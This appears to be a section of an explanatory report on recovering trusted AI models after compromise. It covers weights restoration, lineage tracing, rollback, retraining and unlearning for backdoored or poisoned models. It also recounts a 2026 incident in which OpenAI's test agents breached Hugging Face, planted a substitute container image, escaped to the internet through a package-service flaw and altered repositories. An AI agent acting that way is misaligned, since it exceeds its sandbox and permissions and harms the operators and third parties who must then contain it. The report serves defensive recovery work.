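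Records are especially useful after someone discovers a problem. Suppose a developer learns a backdoor's trigger and finds it in 250 documents in the training corpus. If the records show that all 250 came from three websites, the developer can examine everything else from those sites and warn others who used the same data. Data like Draganov and colleagues' has no trigger phrase to search for, but a record of which model generated each dataset would still show which datasets came from a suspect teacher.

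Signed records also make it easier to hold a supplier responsible. A company that signs a false statement about its training data cannot easily deny making it, and a customer can use the statement in a contract dispute. This probably deters established companies more than attackers with stolen or disposable accounts.

Despite the attacks they demonstrated, Hu and colleagues still want developers to treat the origin of the training corpus as part of an agent's security, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of both the data and the trained model.

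## How is a trusted version restored after a compromise?

If an intruder replaced a weights file, the operator can delete the replacement and load a verified copy of the original. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer's original weights already contain the effect. Every checkpoint saved after the model first trained on the bad data may also contain it, as may every model derived from those checkpoints.

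### Replacing an altered file

To restore a file, the operator needs a copy from before the intrusion and a hash recorded at the time and kept out of the intruder's reach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face. In response, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig recommended backing up model weights as rigorously as databases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. A nightly backup that overwrites the previous one would soon contain only the altered file, so the operator should keep several dated copies.

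If the intruder also stole the publisher's signing key, a valid signature is not enough to trust a version, and the operator has to rely on a hash or a transparency log entry from before the theft.

Copying the file is quick. On Kliukovkin's test machine, downloading and hashing a 140 GB model took 37 minutes in total. But the operator also has to find every server that kept a local copy, because those servers could keep using the altered file after the operator repairs the central one.

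During the same incident, one of the agents placed a substitute container image in OpenAI's package cache under the name of a trusted image. In its technical report, OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any program had run the substitute. Whether anyone used the substitute matters for recovery, because restoring a file does not repair anything made with the altered version. For example, a user who fine-tuned or quantized an altered model has to repeat the work from the restored file.

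### Timing the recovery of a model family

To measure how long recovery from poisoned training data takes, analysts can record the time from the alert to each of four events: the developer lists the affected datasets, the developer lists the affected models, users of those models receive a warning, and those users get a trusted replacement.

Suppose an alert leads a developer to 250 poisoned documents in a dataset called D. The developer used D to train two base models, A and B, each in a run of 60 days. Five other models descend from these two:

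| Model | How its publisher made it | Parent on record |
|---|---|---|
| A-chat | Fine-tuned A | A |
| A-small | Quantized A | A |
| A-chat-small | Quantized A-chat | A-chat |
| B-chat | Fine-tuned B | B |
| Nurse | Fine-tuned B | None |

Within six hours of the alert, the developer confirms that none of its other datasets contain the documents. Within another two hours, it uses its records to trace D to A and B, and from there to four of the derivatives. It warns the users of these six models the next day. The warning does not cover Nurse, which another company published without naming a parent. On day 9, a lineage test matches Nurse with B, and Nurse's publisher confirms the match. Nurse's users receive a warning on day 10.

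The developer needed nine days to find the seven affected models in this example, though it could report that it found them all in eight hours. In practice it could not know whether there were more, since other descendants might also lack a parent record. The list of datasets can grow too. If A had written practice questions for another corpus, those questions might carry the effect, and the developer would have to trace the models trained on them.

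Users can stop using a compromised model as soon as they hear about the problem, so their exposure depends more on how quickly they are warned than on how quickly the developer releases a replacement. An analyst should state whether the measured delay ends when the developer publishes a notice or when users receive it. People who downloaded an open model anonymously may never see the notice.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

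Suppose model A trained on dataset D, which contains all the poisoned documents, only during the last 15 days of a 60-day run. The developer can return to the checkpoint from day 45 and repeat the last 15 days without D. This requires that checkpoint, the other values needed to resume training, and a log of when each dataset was used.

B trained on D throughout its run, with the 250 documents scattered at random. On average, the first of them appears 1/251 of the way through the run, less than six hours into 60 days. Going back to the last clean checkpoint would therefore preserve almost none of the training.

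If the developer starts work on both base models on day 2 and can train them at the same time, the family recovers on this schedule:

| Model | Work needed | Replacement ready |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 days of training from the old checkpoint | Day 17 |
| A-small | A few hours of quantization | Day 17 |
| A-chat | 2 days of fine-tuning | Day 19 |
| A-chat-small | A few hours of quantization | Day 19 |
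| B | 60 days of training from the start | Day 62 |
| B-chat | 3 days of fine-tuning | Day 65 |
| Nurse | 3 days of fine-tuning by its publisher | Day 65 |

The average is about 38 days, excluding testing. If the developer withdrew B and no one replaced its descendants, the average for the other four models would be 18 days. A report that gives an average recovery time therefore also needs to give the number of models that nobody replaced.

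### Retraining without the bad data

Retraining from new random weights removes the influence of every document the developer leaves out, but finding all the poisoned documents is difficult. Draganov and colleagues' attack still largely worked after the data had been filtered by a model given a full description of the attack. A developer who relied on such a filter could therefore spend 60 days retraining and end up with a model that still has much of the unwanted effect.

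A developer with records of origin can instead leave out everything from the websites that supplied the 250 documents, including poison that no filter recognizes. This also discards good text, and it does not help if the attacker published elsewhere too. The developer should train on stored copies of the remaining pages, because downloading them again could bring in new poison.

If the developer knows the trigger, they can try it on the new model. If the model responds to it, the developer missed some of the poisoned documents.

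### Further training

Continuing to train B on clean text for 1 percent of the original run would take about 14 hours instead of 60 days. However, clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean post-training, and one that Souly and colleagues tested weakened only slowly.

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it and then test the result, but the tests may cover too few cases. Hu and colleagues' trigger, for example, was a word that could appear in many file paths, so a model might learn to ignore the word in the paths used for retraining and still react to it in others. The attacker may also have planted a second trigger the developer has not found.

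### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to produce the model that the developer would have gotten by training without certain documents. Approximate methods do this by adjusting the existing weights. One method changes the weights to raise the model's error on the unwanted documents, the reverse of ordinary training.

Subtracting an old update from the current weights does not exactly recover the weights that training would have produced without it, because later updates depended on it. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, a poisoned update adds 0.1, and each of two later clean updates removes a tenth of the weight's current value. The weight ends at 0.891. Without the poisoned update it would have ended at 0.81, but subtracting 0.1 from 0.891 gives 0.791. In a real model, billions of weights also affect one another's updates, which makes the error much harder to calculate.

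The developer can check whether the model now predicts the 250 documents no better than text it was not trained on. That would be evidence that the model no longer retains their wording, but the backdoor might still work, so the developer also has to test the trigger, as it would after further training. Test results alone cannot prove that the documents have no remaining influence, so an auditor would also want to know exactly what procedure the developer followed.

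Exact unlearning avoids this doubt by retraining, but it can limit how much retraining is needed. The developer prepares for it by dividing the corpus into, for example, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove a document, it retrains only the model whose part contained it. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random, the chance that a given part contains none is 0.95 to the power of 250, or about 3 in a million, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. If it had instead kept each website's documents together in one part, poison from three websites would affect at most three models, or 15 percent of the training. However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. This method also cannot restore B, because the developer trained it as a single model.

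Both kinds of unlearning, like retraining, require a list of the documents to remove, which is hard to compile when the poisoned documents look harmless.

### What Hugging Face said about its models and datasets

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, 2026, and the company cut off their access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Three days later, Hugging Face said in its first statement that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it was still assessing whether the breach had affected customer or partner data.

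On July 27, the company published a fuller and more definite account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed connected to the test they were trying to solve, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

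noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the container images and packages matched their expected digests (hashes). The first statement had already described them as "verified clean", so this check probably took no more than about three days. Neither the July 16 statement nor the July 27 summary describes how the hosted models and datasets were checked or how long it took, so an analyst could not calculate a time-to-validate for them.

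A complete comparison would have been a large but feasible job. If the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün searched averaged 5 GB each, one machine hashing 2 GB per second would need about 95 days, and 100 machines would need about a day. Hugging Face could have avoided most of this work by examining only files that changed between July 11 and 13, but the result would be reliable only if the change logs were complete and the intruders could not alter them.

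Some of Hugging Face's other findings have explicit limits. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face found no database writes from the servers it examined, and that the agents had obtained permission to write to some of its systems. According to noze, a review found no unauthorized commits or branches in Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI, however, states that its agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change that was never released. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face counted only changes that shipped, as *Plain English* describes the finding.

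The word "affected" is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI also describes an agent reusing a public dataset repository on the site to store private data. Whether that repository counts as an affected dataset depends on who owned it and whether anyone else relied on it.

### How OpenAI traced its own models

OpenAI had to find every copy and descendant of the research model that drove most of the attack. It wanted to contain models that had misbehaved, not repair poisoned ones, but the task of tracing them was similar. Its technical report gives these dates:

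| Date in July | Event | Days since the first evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its models may have been involved | 0 |
| 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work using this family of models and locked the weights | 3 |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 5 |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint, which had seen little use | 9 |

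The time to identify the affected models was therefore three days by the first report and at least nine by the last. The company was tracing internal models on its own systems, so a developer tracing published models would probably miss more.

The servers also needed restoring, and an earlier attempt shows that a quick return to service is a poor measure of recovery. On July 5, OpenAI took offline the service that supplied software packages to the test environment, after agents had compromised it. Cyber-security tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents exploited a separate flaw in the same service and reached the internet. After the larger incident, OpenAI began fully rebuilding the affected computing cluster, database and storage.

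OpenAI withdrew the prototype instead of trying to repair it. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, the model had trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If that experience shaped its behavior, rebuilding the servers could not have undone the effect. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, so it could withdraw it without a replacement ready.
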